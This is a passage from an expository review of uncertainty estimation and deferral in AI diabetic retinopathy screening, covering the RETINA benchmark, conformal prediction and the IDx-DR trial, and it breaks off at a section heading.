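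But in this example the classifier's answer is the better guide to which photographs should go to a doctor. Software that can't see the records would be wrong about half of these patients, while a doctor who can see them would be right about all of them. So the software should sometimes pass on a photograph even when doctors agree about it. When doctors disagree about a photograph, one doctor's opinion does little to settle the diagnosis, and the patient may need several.

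### Dividing doctors' time between easy and hard cases

Automation can pay for those extra opinions. If a clinic has 900 photographs and enough doctors' time to grade each one once, the software could grade 600 and leave time for three doctors to grade each of the other 300. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, set this up as an optimisation. Let S be the photographs the software grades alone and T the rest, and let B be the number of gradings the doctors can provide. The aim is to choose S, T and the number of doctors k for each photograph so as to minimise

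Σ over S of g(x) + Σ over T of f(x, k), with the k's adding up to at most B

where g(x) is the software's expected error on photograph x and f(x, k) is the expected error of k doctors. The photographs the software should take are those for which f is largest compared with g, and these aren't always the ones on which it has the least doubt. The software should keep a photograph it finds difficult if doctors find it harder still.

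The team trained two small networks to estimate these errors, one for the software and one for the doctors. They scored all decisions against agreed grades, so that doctors' mistakes counted too. Doctors working alone made the wrong referral decision on about 5.5% of photographs and the software on 4%. The best division of photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because a doctor was less likely than the software to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs.

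When the team ranked photographs by the errors doctors and software had actually made, the gain was much larger. No clinic could rank photographs this way, but the result shows how much could be gained by predicting errors better.

The software made no mistakes on the 44% of photographs it ranked as safest for automation, or on the safest 35% when it ranked them using only its own uncertainty estimates. These are the study's most attractive figures for anyone who wants software to clear patients without a human check, but they come from one test set with unusually reliable grades. On a second set with noisier grades the figure was 10%, though it would have been 24% if one of the three training runs had not made two errors early in its ranking. Software that made no errors on 800 photographs could still have a true error rate of nearly 0.4%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three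 by the number of cases.

Raghu and colleagues counted a missed disease and a false alarm as one error each. They also set the software's threshold so that it flagged as many photographs as the doctors did by majority vote. Krause and colleagues found that doctors miss many more cases of referable disease than they wrongly flag, so matching the doctors' number probably gave the software some of the same tendency to flag too few.

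### A missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Entropy has the same defect. It is 0.47 bits whether the probability of referable disease is 0.1 or 0.9, but a mistake at 0.1 means sending a sick patient home, while a mistake at 0.9 means an unnecessary appointment.

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, referral is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 50%, the average harm is equal to 0.5 false alarms with referral and 5 without it. At 9%, it is about 0.91 either way. A doctor who was always right would therefore prevent nearly twice as much harm by looking at the 9% photograph as by looking at the 50% one. Ranking the photographs by entropy would reverse this order, because entropy is 0.44 bits at 9% and 1 bit at 50%.

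Toledo-Cortés, De La Pava and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to treat false negatives and false positives differently in *Hybrid Deep Learning Gaussian Process for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification*. They fed the features a network had learned to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that returns a standard deviation with every prediction. On the Kaggle images, the standard deviation was higher for diseased eyes that the system had called healthy than for eyes it had correctly cleared. For Messidor-2, they therefore reclassified as referable any eye that the system had called non-referable with a standard deviation above 0.84, but left uncertain positives unchanged.

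With the rule in place, sensitivity on Messidor-2 was only 72.4%, slightly below the 73.7% of an ordinary network trained on the same features. The Kaggle result is also less encouraging than it seems, because by Toledo-Cortés and colleagues' count every referable eye in that test set was at grade 4. The set came from Voets and colleagues, so if the count is right, their AUC of 0.951 also came from an easier task than finding grade 2 or worse.

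### Doubt about particular grades

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, proposed a more refined answer in February 2026. Ordinary measures add up doubt over all the grades, so a photograph can rank as doubtful because the network wavers between grades 0 and 1, which makes no difference to referral. Their method gives each grade its own share of the doubt about the model:

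C = ½ × (variance of the grade's probability across passes) ÷ (average of that probability)

The shares add up to approximately the mutual information. Dividing by the average matters for rare grades, because a probability that is always small can't vary much. If a grade's probability averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its share is 0.01. If it averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, its variance is a quarter as large but its share is 0.025. The score also stays low when a referable grade is nearly certain. It therefore tends to be higher for eyes in which referable disease looks unlikely but its predicted probability varies between passes, which are the eyes where the model could miss disease.

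Toure and Stephens pooled 39,970 photographs, 88% of them from EyePACS, and kept all of each patient's photographs on the same side of the split. They merged grades 3 and 4. Their main network used a probability distribution instead of a single value for each weight in nearly all its layers, and they ran every photograph through it 30 times. They ranked the photographs by the share for grade 2 or the share for the merged grade, whichever was larger, and compared this ranking with nine others on 7,948 test photographs. They then repeated the comparison with an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout.

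The table shows the miss rate, meaning the share of referable eyes kept by the network that it called non-referable. The first figure in each cell is the average over all deferral rates and the second is the rate when 20% of photographs are deferred:

| Ranking | Distributions over weights | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 60.4% / 40.1% | 24.9% / 29.4% |
| Doubt about the model, all grades | 43.6% / 33.9% | 42.5% / 45.9% |
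| Per-grade score | 28.5% / 30.2% | 41.9% / 39.0% |
| Cross-boundary score | 41.6% / 33.5% | 19.7% / 31.6% |

The cross-boundary score, also from Toure and Stephens, is high when probability moves between a referable and a non-referable grade from one pass to the next. The per-grade score ranked images best for the first network but poorly for the second, where plain entropy had the lowest miss rate at 20% deferral. Toure and Stephens attribute the reversal to dropout, which made the approximation behind their formula less accurate for the rare grades. A clinic would have to repeat this table's comparison on its own network to choose a ranking.

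Merging the four grades into referable and non-referable before calculating the doubt about the model may be a simpler way to get the same benefit. Toure and Stephens tried this with the first network, and it did about as well as the per-grade score (28.4% against 28.5%). They left it out of the main comparison because the calculation sometimes failed when a probability was close to 0 or 1. The Leibig and Filos teams had classified images only as referable or non-referable from the start, so doubt between grades 0 and 1 never affected their rankings for referable disease.

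### Confident misses

Deferral can't catch a diseased eye that the network calls healthy with little doubt. Toure and Stephens's first network called 655 of the 1,777 referable eyes in the test set healthy (37%), including 107 of the 455 eyes at grade 3 or 4. The average doubt about the model was almost the same for those 107 eyes as for the ones whose severe disease it recognised (0.024 against 0.026, in units slightly larger than bits).

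Deferring the eyes with the highest predictive entropy raised the miss rate among the remaining eyes from 37% with no deferral to 40% at a deferral rate of 20%. The average over all deferral rates was 60%. The doctor received many diseased eyes that the network had already detected, while those it had classified as healthy with high confidence were not deferred. The network was especially weak, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.65 and photographs only 256 pixels across. A better network would make fewer confident misses, but ranking eyes by entropy would not identify the ones that remained.

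Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a picture is suitable for grading. Leibig and colleagues showed their networks 49,101 pictures of ordinary objects. The networks were less certain about these, on average, than about retinal photographs, but the ranges overlapped, so a threshold on uncertainty wouldn't reliably exclude unusable pictures. A separate program that checked how closely each picture resembled the training photographs was much better at distinguishing the objects from the retinas.

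### When the doctor is wrong

Leibig and colleagues, Filos and colleagues, and Toure and Stephens all scored only the photographs that the network kept. Using such a score to judge the whole arrangement amounts to assuming that the doctor grades every deferred photograph correctly. In Krause and colleagues' study, general ophthalmologists working alone missed about a quarter of referable photographs. Toure and Stephens's published figures make it possible to estimate what a doctor like that would do to their results. The table covers the 1,777 referable eyes at a deferral rate of 20%, with approximate numbers:

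| Ranking | Referable eyes deferred | Missed in total, perfect doctor | Missed in total, doctor who misses a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0 | 655 | 655 |
| Predictive entropy | 750 | 410 | 600 |
| Doubt about the model, all grades | 590 | 400 | 550 |
| Per-grade score | 480 | 390 | 510 |

With a perfect doctor, the three rankings differ by about 20 missed eyes, so the large differences in miss rate come mostly from how many diseased eyes each ranking leaves with the network. With a fallible doctor, the per-grade score has a clearer advantage, because it defers fewer eyes that the network would have flagged correctly and the doctor might miss. Even so, 510 misses means a sensitivity of about 71%, well below the 85% that England expects of its graders. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that doctors do as well on deferred photographs as on ordinary ones,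 and deferral selects the hard ones.

Wrong grades in the Kaggle images distort the count of the network's errors. If a network confidently and correctly classifies an eye as healthy but the contest's clinician graded it 2, the experiment records a confident miss. Leibig and colleagues suggested using such cases to find bad labels, since the network may well be right when its output differs from the grade and its uncertainty is low. Someone has to look at the photograph again to find out whether the network or the grade is wrong.

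## When the patients and cameras change: the RETINA benchmark

Most of the deferral experiments described so far tested a network on photographs from the same clinics that supplied its training images. A clinic that buys grading software usually has different cameras and patients, and it still needs the software to defer the cases it would get wrong. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the RETINA benchmark, a public set of tests for this. The paper's plain network separated diseased eyes from healthy ones better on Indian photographs than on American ones. But when it deferred the Indian photographs it was least sure of, its score on the rest fell sharply.

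Filos and colleagues had run a smaller version of the Indian test in 2019, with a less alarming result. Their networks, trained on the Kaggle images, had AUCs of about 82% on American photographs and 74% to 77% on Indian ones. Deferring half of the Indian photographs still raised the AUC of their best method, an ensemble of dropout networks, from 77.2% to 82.3%, and its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%.

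### The two tests

Both RETINA tests ask whether an eye is at grade 2 or worse. Jorge Cuadros of EyePACS advised on their design.

In the country test, a network trains on American photographs and is tested on Indian ones. A developer might well have to train on another country's photographs, because countries without widespread screening have few graded ones.

The severity test trains a network only on eyes at grades 0 to 2 and tests it on eyes at grades 3 and 4. Severe eyes are rare, so a real training set might contain almost none.

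| | Training photographs | Familiar test photographs | Shifted test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country test | 35,126 American | 42,670 American | 2,929 Indian |
| Severity test | 33,545 at grades 0–2 | 40,727 at grades 0–2 | 3,524 at grades 3–4 |

The 3,524 severe eyes are evidently the 1,943 in the test photographs plus the 1,581 that the researchers removed from the training set, since the numbers add up exactly.

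The Indian photographs are the APTOS set, which another contest released in 2019. Band and colleagues used 2,929 of its 3,662 photographs for testing and kept the other 733 for choosing settings in a separate experiment. The pictures came from different cameras and are noisier than the American ones. Some are blurred, some have a dim background, and others have odd effects around the edge of the retina. Disease is also more common in them, with about 41% of the whole APTOS set referable, against 19% of the American test photographs. The researchers processed both sets with the Kaggle winner's colour correction and trimming.

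### The networks

Every network was a ResNet-50, a common design with about ten times as many weights as the networks Filos and colleagues used. The plain version has one fixed value for each weight. The benchmark compares it with Monte Carlo dropout and with four methods that replace each fixed value with a probability distribution and draw a new value from it on each pass.

Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own bell curve, independent of all the others. Training looks for the set of curves, q, that maximises

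average over q of log p(grades | photographs, weights) − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term favors weights that predict the clinicians' grades. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the curves differ from a starting distribution p, and it discourages curves that are narrower than the photographs justify.

The other three methods are variations on this one. The radial version changes how weights are drawn from their distributions during training, to make the training signal less noisy. The rank-1 version keeps a fixed table of weights and multiplies its rows and columns by random numbers, so it needs far fewer distributions. Function-space variational inference applies the penalty to the network's outputs instead of its weights.

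Band and colleagues tested each method alone and in ensembles of three networks. They tried at least 32 combinations of settings per method and picked the one with the best AUC on American photographs they had held back. They then trained each method with its chosen settings six times from different random starts. For every method, they ranked photographs for deferral by predictive entropy.

### What happened on the Indian photographs

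The table gives the AUC, in percent, on the photographs the network kept:

| Method | US, none deferred | US, 50% | US, 70% | India, none deferred | India, 50% | India, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Function-space inference | 88.5 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 77.2 |
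| Mean-field inference | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 85.4 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

On American photographs, deferral worked as it had in earlier experiments. On Indian photographs, the plain network scored nearly five points higher before deferring any cases, but its performance fell close to chance as it deferred more of them.

Mean-field inference held up on the Indian photographs, and so did an ensemble of rank-1 networks (94.1%, then 94.9% and 92.4%). But mean-field inference was among the weakest methods on the American photographs. Anyone choosing from the American results would have picked dropout, which was the best there at every deferral rate but fell to 65.3% on the Indian photographs.

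### Why the AUC before deferral hid the problem

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, but deferral depends on their values, because the network keeps the photographs with scores near 0 or 1, where entropy is lowest.

Suppose a new camera pushes every score up, so that healthy eyes score 0.95 and diseased eyes 0.99 (the numbers are invented). Every diseased eye still scores above every healthy one, so the AUC is 100%. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5 the network flags every healthy eye, and a clinic that defers scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would defer none of these eyes.

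Something similar probably happened to the plain network. One sign is its log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer) over all photographs. A mistake made with 99% confidence scores 4.6, and one made with 60% confidence scores 0.9. The plain network's log loss rose from 1.27 on American photographs to 2.68 on Indian ones, although its AUC improved. The log loss of the ensemble of mean-field networks rose only from 0.53 to 0.72.

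The usual clinical standard, which England sets for human graders, would also have misled a buyer. Only the dropout networks could meet it on American photographs, but nearly all the methods could on Indian ones.

Entropy also failed to identify unfamiliar photographs. Band and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well it separated Indian photographs from American ones. The plain network scored 37.6%, worse than chance, so an Indian photograph usually had *lower* entropy than an American one. A clinic in India using a threshold set on American patients would probably have seen fewer deferrals than it expected. Mean-field inference scored 51.2%, about chance, so its entropy did not separate the two sets even though it did well on the Indian photographs.

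### Which photographs the network kept

An AUC of 55.4% sounds as if the network was guessing, but its accuracy shows that it wasn't. The counts of wrong answers here come from the published percentages:

| Indian photographs | None deferred | 50% deferred | 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs kept | 2,929 | 1,465 | 879 |
| Plain network, accuracy | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Plain network, wrong answers | 404 | 182 | 128 |
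| Wrong answers if deferral were random | 404 | 202 | 121 |
| Mean-field inference, accuracy | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Mean-field inference, wrong answers | 466 | 116 | 64 |

The plain network still correctly classified about 85% of the photographs it kept. Accuracy can be that high while the AUC is that low if a large majority of the kept photographs belong to one class. Suppose the 879 photographs show 735 referable eyes, all correctly flagged, and 144 non-referable eyes, 128 of them wrongly flagged. Accuracy is then 85.4%, but the AUC is about 56%, because most of the non-referable eyes have scores as high as the referable ones.

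Accuracy and AUC would be the same if the results for healthy and diseased eyes were swapped. The network would then have kept 735 healthy eyes, correctly cleared, and 144 diseased ones, of which it confidently missed 128, and the danger to patients would be far greater.

A third measure in the benchmark's appendix, the area under the precision-recall curve, separates the two cases. It is roughly the share of flagged photographs that are referable, averaged over all thresholds, and would be about 85% in the first case and 26% in the mirror image. For the plain network on Indian photographs it was 89.7% before deferral and averaged 92.3% over all deferral rates. An average that high rules out a long stretch of very low values. So the network most likely kept diseased eyes it had correctly flagged, along with false alarms it was just as sure about, and sent most of the healthy eyes to the doctor.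 This is an inference, because Band and colleagues don't report sensitivity and specificity for the kept photographs.

If it is right, the fall to 55.4% exaggerates the risk of missed disease. But deferral would still have worked poorly. Doctors would have graded 70% of the photographs, and the network would have been wrong slightly more often on the remaining 30% than on photographs picked at random.

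Confident false alarms have at least two possible causes. The researchers gave mistakes on referable eyes extra weight in training because those eyes were rare, and this weighting tends to push scores upwards. Different people also graded the two collections and may have drawn the line between grades 1 and 2 in different places, so some "false alarms" may be eyes that an American grader would have called referable.

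Band and colleagues tested whether the larger share of diseased eyes in the Indian set caused the failure. They drew a sample of 10,000 from the Indian photographs, with repeats, so that the five grades appeared in the American proportions. The AUC before deferral went up, and deferral worked slightly better, but at high deferral rates it still worked much worse than on American photographs. They suspect that the cameras or the patients are responsible. However, their test changed only the mix of photographs the network started with, and the network could still keep a lopsided selection after deferral.

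AUC on the photographs a model keeps can be misleading even when deferral works. In the severity test, a deep ensemble's AUC on familiar photographs fell from 85.1% to 82.0% when it deferred half of them, while its accuracy rose from 89.3% to 96.3%. For the Indian photographs, accuracy is therefore better evidence of the failure than the more dramatic AUCs.

### Small choices that changed the result

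The Kaggle winner's colour correction averages an area around each pixel, and the user has to choose the size of that area. The benchmark's default was a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. When Band and colleagues widened it to 15, the deep ensemble's AUC on Indian photographs at 70% deferral rose from 67.4% to 82.2%. Testing only on American photographs would not have led to this change, because the default generally did better on them.

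Graded photographs from the new setting also helped. In a separate experiment the researchers chose each method's settings using the 733 spare Indian photographs alongside American ones. They did not train on the Indian photographs. The table gives accuracy on the Indian test photographs, averaged over all deferral rates:

| Method | Settings chosen on US photographs | Settings chosen on both |
|---|---|---|
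| Plain network | 87.3% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| Ensemble of function-space networks | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| Ensemble of radial networks | 80.8% | 94.6% |

The ensemble of function-space networks gained over three points on the Indian photographs and lost only half a point on the American ones (96.6% to 96.1%). The plain network and the deep ensemble barely changed, so a few hundred local photographs do not substantially improve every method. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the same patient could have one eye among the 733 local photographs and the other in the test set.

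### The severity test

The networks coped better with unfamiliar disease than with unfamiliar cameras. Every eye in the severe test set is referable, so accuracy on it is the same thing as sensitivity:

| Method | None deferred | 50% deferred | 70% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
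| Mean-field inference | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% |
| Radial mean-field inference | 52.0% | 59.3% | 63.9% |

Band and colleagues expected something like this, because many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the signs at grade 2. A network that has learned to detect haemorrhages should also be able to handle an eye that has more of them. Some signs are new, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, but an eye with a new sign usually has familiar ones as well. The photographs also came from the same clinics and cameras as the training images, so they differed only in the severity of the disease.

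Accuracy rose steadily with deferral for most methods. A clinic could use such a curve to plan its staffing, by finding how many photographs a grader must see to reach a target accuracy, or what accuracy its existing graders would allow. The Indian results gave no such curve.

Serious misses remain after deferral. Before deferral, the plain network called about 900 of the 3,524 severe eyes non-referable. After deferring half of the severe eyes, it still missed about 120 of those it kept, compared with about nine for dropout. The researchers' entropy plots show many wrong answers with very low entropy at grades 3 and 4 for the plain network, mean-field inference and the rank-1 method. No practical deferral threshold would send those eyes to a doctor, and these patients are the least able to wait a year for their next photograph.

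The figure of 120 is probably also optimistic, because the experiment ranked severe eyes only against each other, whereas a clinic would rank them among all patients' eyes. The plain network tended to give severe eyes slightly lower entropy than ordinary ones, so at a deferral rate of 50%, fewer than half of the severe eyes would probably reach the doctor.

Mean-field inference did well on the Indian photographs but worse than the plain network on severe eyes, while dropout showed the opposite pattern. A developer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can't use these results to choose between the two methods.

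### Larger networks and newer methods

Later teams ran much bigger networks on the same tests. In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) adapted a vision transformer with about 325 million weights, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it first on very large collections of ordinary pictures and then on the Kaggle images. To estimate its uncertainty, they added a form of ensemble that needs little extra computation and a modified final layer.

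Before deferral, the large network did slightly better than the best RETINA ensembles on Indian photographs (AUC 95.2% against 94.6%) but worse on American ones (88.9% against 92.5%). Deferral still did not work properly on the Indian photographs, where none of the large networks became steadily more accurate as they deferred more. Beyond certain deferral rates, they tended to assign too much confidence to wrong answers and too little to correct ones. Averaged over all deferral rates, Tran and colleagues' main network had an accuracy of 90.4% and their best variant 91.2%, compared with 92.8% for the much smaller ensemble of rank-1 networks in the original benchmark.

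The severity test went well again. There the large network's accuracy averaged 96.9%, and it did rise steadily with deferral.

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) presents the function-space method and also uses the test that moves from American to Indian photographs. In the benchmark's own comparison, the method did better than the plain network but still fell from 94.1% to 77.2%. It did really well only when Indian photographs were used to choose its settings.

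Results from 2026 are similar. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) tested a related transfer, from Indian photographs to the Chinese DDR set. The system used image features from the retinal foundation model RETFound, without further training, and added a small final layer designed to be less certain about images unlike its training examples. On 366 Indian photographs, it deferred 73 and missed no referable eye among the rest. On 1,878 Chinese photographs, without retraining, it missed 616 of 844 referable eyes.

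Deferring the most uncertain fifth of the Chinese photographs left 519 misses, compared with about 493 if a fifth had been deferred at random. The AUC before deferral was only 58%, so the failure was at least visible, unlike in the RETINA test, where the AUC had looked excellent. The system was also crude, using pictures only 224 pixels across, so it is weak evidence of how a well-built product would perform. When Mardhani trained a different final layer on Chinese photographs, deferring a fifth cut the misses from 129 to 72.

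*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, November 2026) compared six ways of measuring a network's uncertainty on 32 public collections covering three eye diseases, with more than 100,000 photographs for diabetic retinopathy. No method was best throughout, and those that needed more computation did not consistently beat the network's ordinary confidence score. Averaging predictions over 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph raised the AUC for retinopathy from 79.2% to 80.6% with a general image network, but lowered it from 81.9% to 76.6% with a retinal one.

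### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible grades, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It works with any network but needs a calibration set of graded photographs that the network wasn't trained on.

The procedure first scores how badly the network did on each calibration photograph, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true grade. It then sorts these scores and finds the value that a chosen share of them do not exceed. For a 90% guarantee with 999 calibration photographs, this is the 900th smallest score. For a new photograph, it keeps every grade whose score would not exceed that value.

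Suppose the 900th score is 0.85. The set then contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.15. For an eye with probabilities of 0.6 for grade 0, 0.1 for grade 1 and 0.3 for grade 2, the set is {0, 2}. A clinic could defer to a doctor any photograph whose set contains both referable and non-referable grades, as this one does. A photograph with the set {0, 1} would not need a doctor, because neither grade leads to a referral. *Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) uses a variant that gives each grade a p-value by comparing its score with the calibration scores, and keeps the grades whose p-value is above the chosen error rate.

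The promise is

P(true grade is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the clinic has chosen. It holds however poor the network is, since a poor network simply produces larger sets. But it assumes that the calibration photographs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that they could have been drawn from the same pool in any order. *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that a shift in the data breaks this assumption. Calibrating on American photographs therefore promises nothing about Indian ones, and a network that is confidently wrong there would return small, wrong sets.

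A change in how common the disease is can also break the guarantee, even if the cameras stay the same. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of non-referable eyes and 70% of referable ones (invented figures). With 19% of eyes referable, as in the American test photographs, the overall rate is just over 90%. With 41% referable, as in the Indian set, it is about 85%, although the rate for each kind of eye is unchanged. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated both kinds of failure on images of tissue samples. It recommends reweighting the calibration set if a hospital knows from past records how common each diagnosis is.

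The obvious remedy is to calibrate on local photographs. Jebeli and colleagues set aside a fifth of their test photographs for this, and the prediction sets then contained the right answer about as often as intended. This is mathematically expected when calibration and test photographs come from the same pool, so the result doesn't show that the method still works when moved to a new country. But a clinic could calibrate the software this way before using it, if people graded photographs from a sample of its own patients.

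So neither the larger networks nor conformal prediction has solved the problem shown by the country result for a clinic without its own graded photographs. For a clinic that has them, the conformal guarantee still holds only on average over all patients. Grades 3 and 4 together make up 4.5% of eyes in the Kaggle training photographs, so a system could leave the correct grade out of its prediction set for every one of those eyes and still meet a 95% guarantee.

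## IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic system authorised in the United States

A company can avoid some of the trouble with unfamiliar cameras by choosing the camera itself. IDx, a company in Iowa, designed IDx-DR for one model of camera and sold it with a training course for operators. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system to detect diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the photographs, a first for AI in any field of medicine. Its maker, now Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

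### From photograph to answer

The camera, a Topcon NW400, can usually photograph the retina without eye drops. The operator takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the optic disc and one on the fovea, and sends all four to a server. A first program checks that they show the right part of the retina and that the focus, colour and exposure are good enough. It reports back within seconds, so the operator can retake pictures while the patient is still there. If three attempts fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times. If those also fail, the system returns "insufficient quality" and no diagnosis.

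A second program then looks for disease, using separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. Another model combines their outputs into one result for the patient, whereas most of the networks described so far go straight from a photograph to a grade. Most of the detectors are convolutional networks trained on more than a million small patches of retina. The microaneurysm detector is an older design that applies a bank of filters at several scales.

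Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) give two reasons for this design in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The detectors partly overlap, so if a small change in the picture causes one to fail, the others may still work. They also argue that haemorrhages and microaneurysms look the same in people of every ethnicity, so a system that searches for them should be less prone to racial bias. This is plausible for the lesions, but the colour of the surrounding retina varies with ethnicity.

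If a patient's photographs pass the quality check, IDx-DR gives one of two results. The positive result reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional", according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. "More than mild" means grade 2 or worse, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. The negative result advises another test in 12 months.

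IDx-DR gives a yes or no result even for a borderline eye. It defers only when the photographs are poor, and those patients are referred to a specialist because no grader is available to read the images.

### The trial in primary care

Between January and July 2017, 900 people with diabetes took part in the trial at ten US primary care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy or symptoms such as lasting blurred vision. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training.

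After each IDx-DR test, a certified photographer dilated the patient's pupils and took four stereoscopic pairs of photographs of each eye, covering more than twice the area of retina that the software analysed, and an OCT scan of the macula. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's results. These images could show lesions outside the software's field of view and swelling that is not visible in a flat photograph, so this reference standard is far stricter than the single grade given to each Kaggle image.

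IDx paid for the trial, and at least one author was affiliated with the company. To limit its influence, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept the results from IDx until the end.

Of the 892 people who completed the tests, 819 had both a reference grade and a software result. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with referable disease and cleared 556 of the other 621, giving a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The trial's main figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that corrects the specificity for a change in recruitment. Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough diseased eyes.

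Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR's sensitivity exceeded a target of 85%. The estimate was above 85%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The trial's formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, and the result comfortably supports that it did.

The software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or above, including all 16 people with proliferative disease. The 25 people it missed were therefore mostly at the mild end of grade 2, though at least one had macular oedema. England's programme would keep most patients like these in routine screening.

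IDx-DR did surprisingly well on macular oedema. OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people. The reading centre recognised the swelling in only six of them from its stereoscopic photographs, while IDx-DR flagged 16. The software can't measure thickness either, so it was presumably detecting other signs of disease in those eyes.

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop to the stricter reference standard, the novice photographers and a less selected group of patients. They also cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining the retina with an ophthalmoscope, had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same ETDRS standard. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but the ophthalmologists evidently missed many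 cases.

Race, sex and age had no significant effect on sensitivity, but the trial had only 198 participants with the disease and could have missed a sizeable effect. If 28% of those participants were Black, as in the whole trial, the margin of error for sensitivity in that group would be about nine percentage points either way.

### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

Disease was common in the trial, at about 24% of participants. Suppose that a practice tests 1,000 people, of whom 10% have referable disease, and that the software performs at its headline figures:

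| | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Cleared | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

About half of the people IDx-DR flags do not have referable disease. In the trial the figure was only 27%, because a larger share of the participants had the disease. Negative results are more reliable, since about one in 64 of the people cleared has referable disease.

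In its decision, reprinted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), the FDA explained that it accepted such misses because retinopathy progresses slowly and next year's test offers another chance to find it. But in a separate study that IDx submitted, 24 people were each tested ten times with different operators and cameras, and 23 of them got the same result every time. If the software misses a patient's faint haemorrhages this year, it will therefore probably miss them again next year unless the disease has advanced. If it has, the trial suggests that the software is likely to catch it.

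The FDA also reasoned that annual eye examinations would detect the disease in some of the patients the device missed. This argument is weaker, because the main case for the device is that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended examination schedule.

### Patients without a result

The table leaves out people for whom the software gives no answer. In the trial, 33 of the 852 people with a reference grade (4%) were in this position, and ten of them had referable disease. Counting them as failures lowers the sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2% (173 of 208) and the specificity from 89.5% to 86.3% (556 of 644). At these rates, 1,000 people would divide as follows:

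| | Referable disease | No referable disease |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | 91 |
| No result | 5 | 32 |
| Cleared | 12 | 777 |

The effect on patients depends on what the practice does next. If it sends everyone without a result to a specialist, 88 of the 100 people with referable disease get an appointment, and the specialist sees 211 people in all. If nobody follows them up, only 83 of the 100 do. (The FDA's summary mostly puts the number without a result at 38 instead of 33, which would barely change these figures.)

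Another 40 people had no reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that the sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the software had been wrong about all of them.

The 73 people left out for either reason differed from those analysed. Nearly half had clouded lenses, or lenses that nobody could assess, compared with a tenth of the people in the analysis. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of the two shares suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand.

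Dilating drops also helped keep the failure rate at 4%. Nearly a quarter of the participants who got a result would not have got one without them.

### The FDA's conditions and the maker's liability

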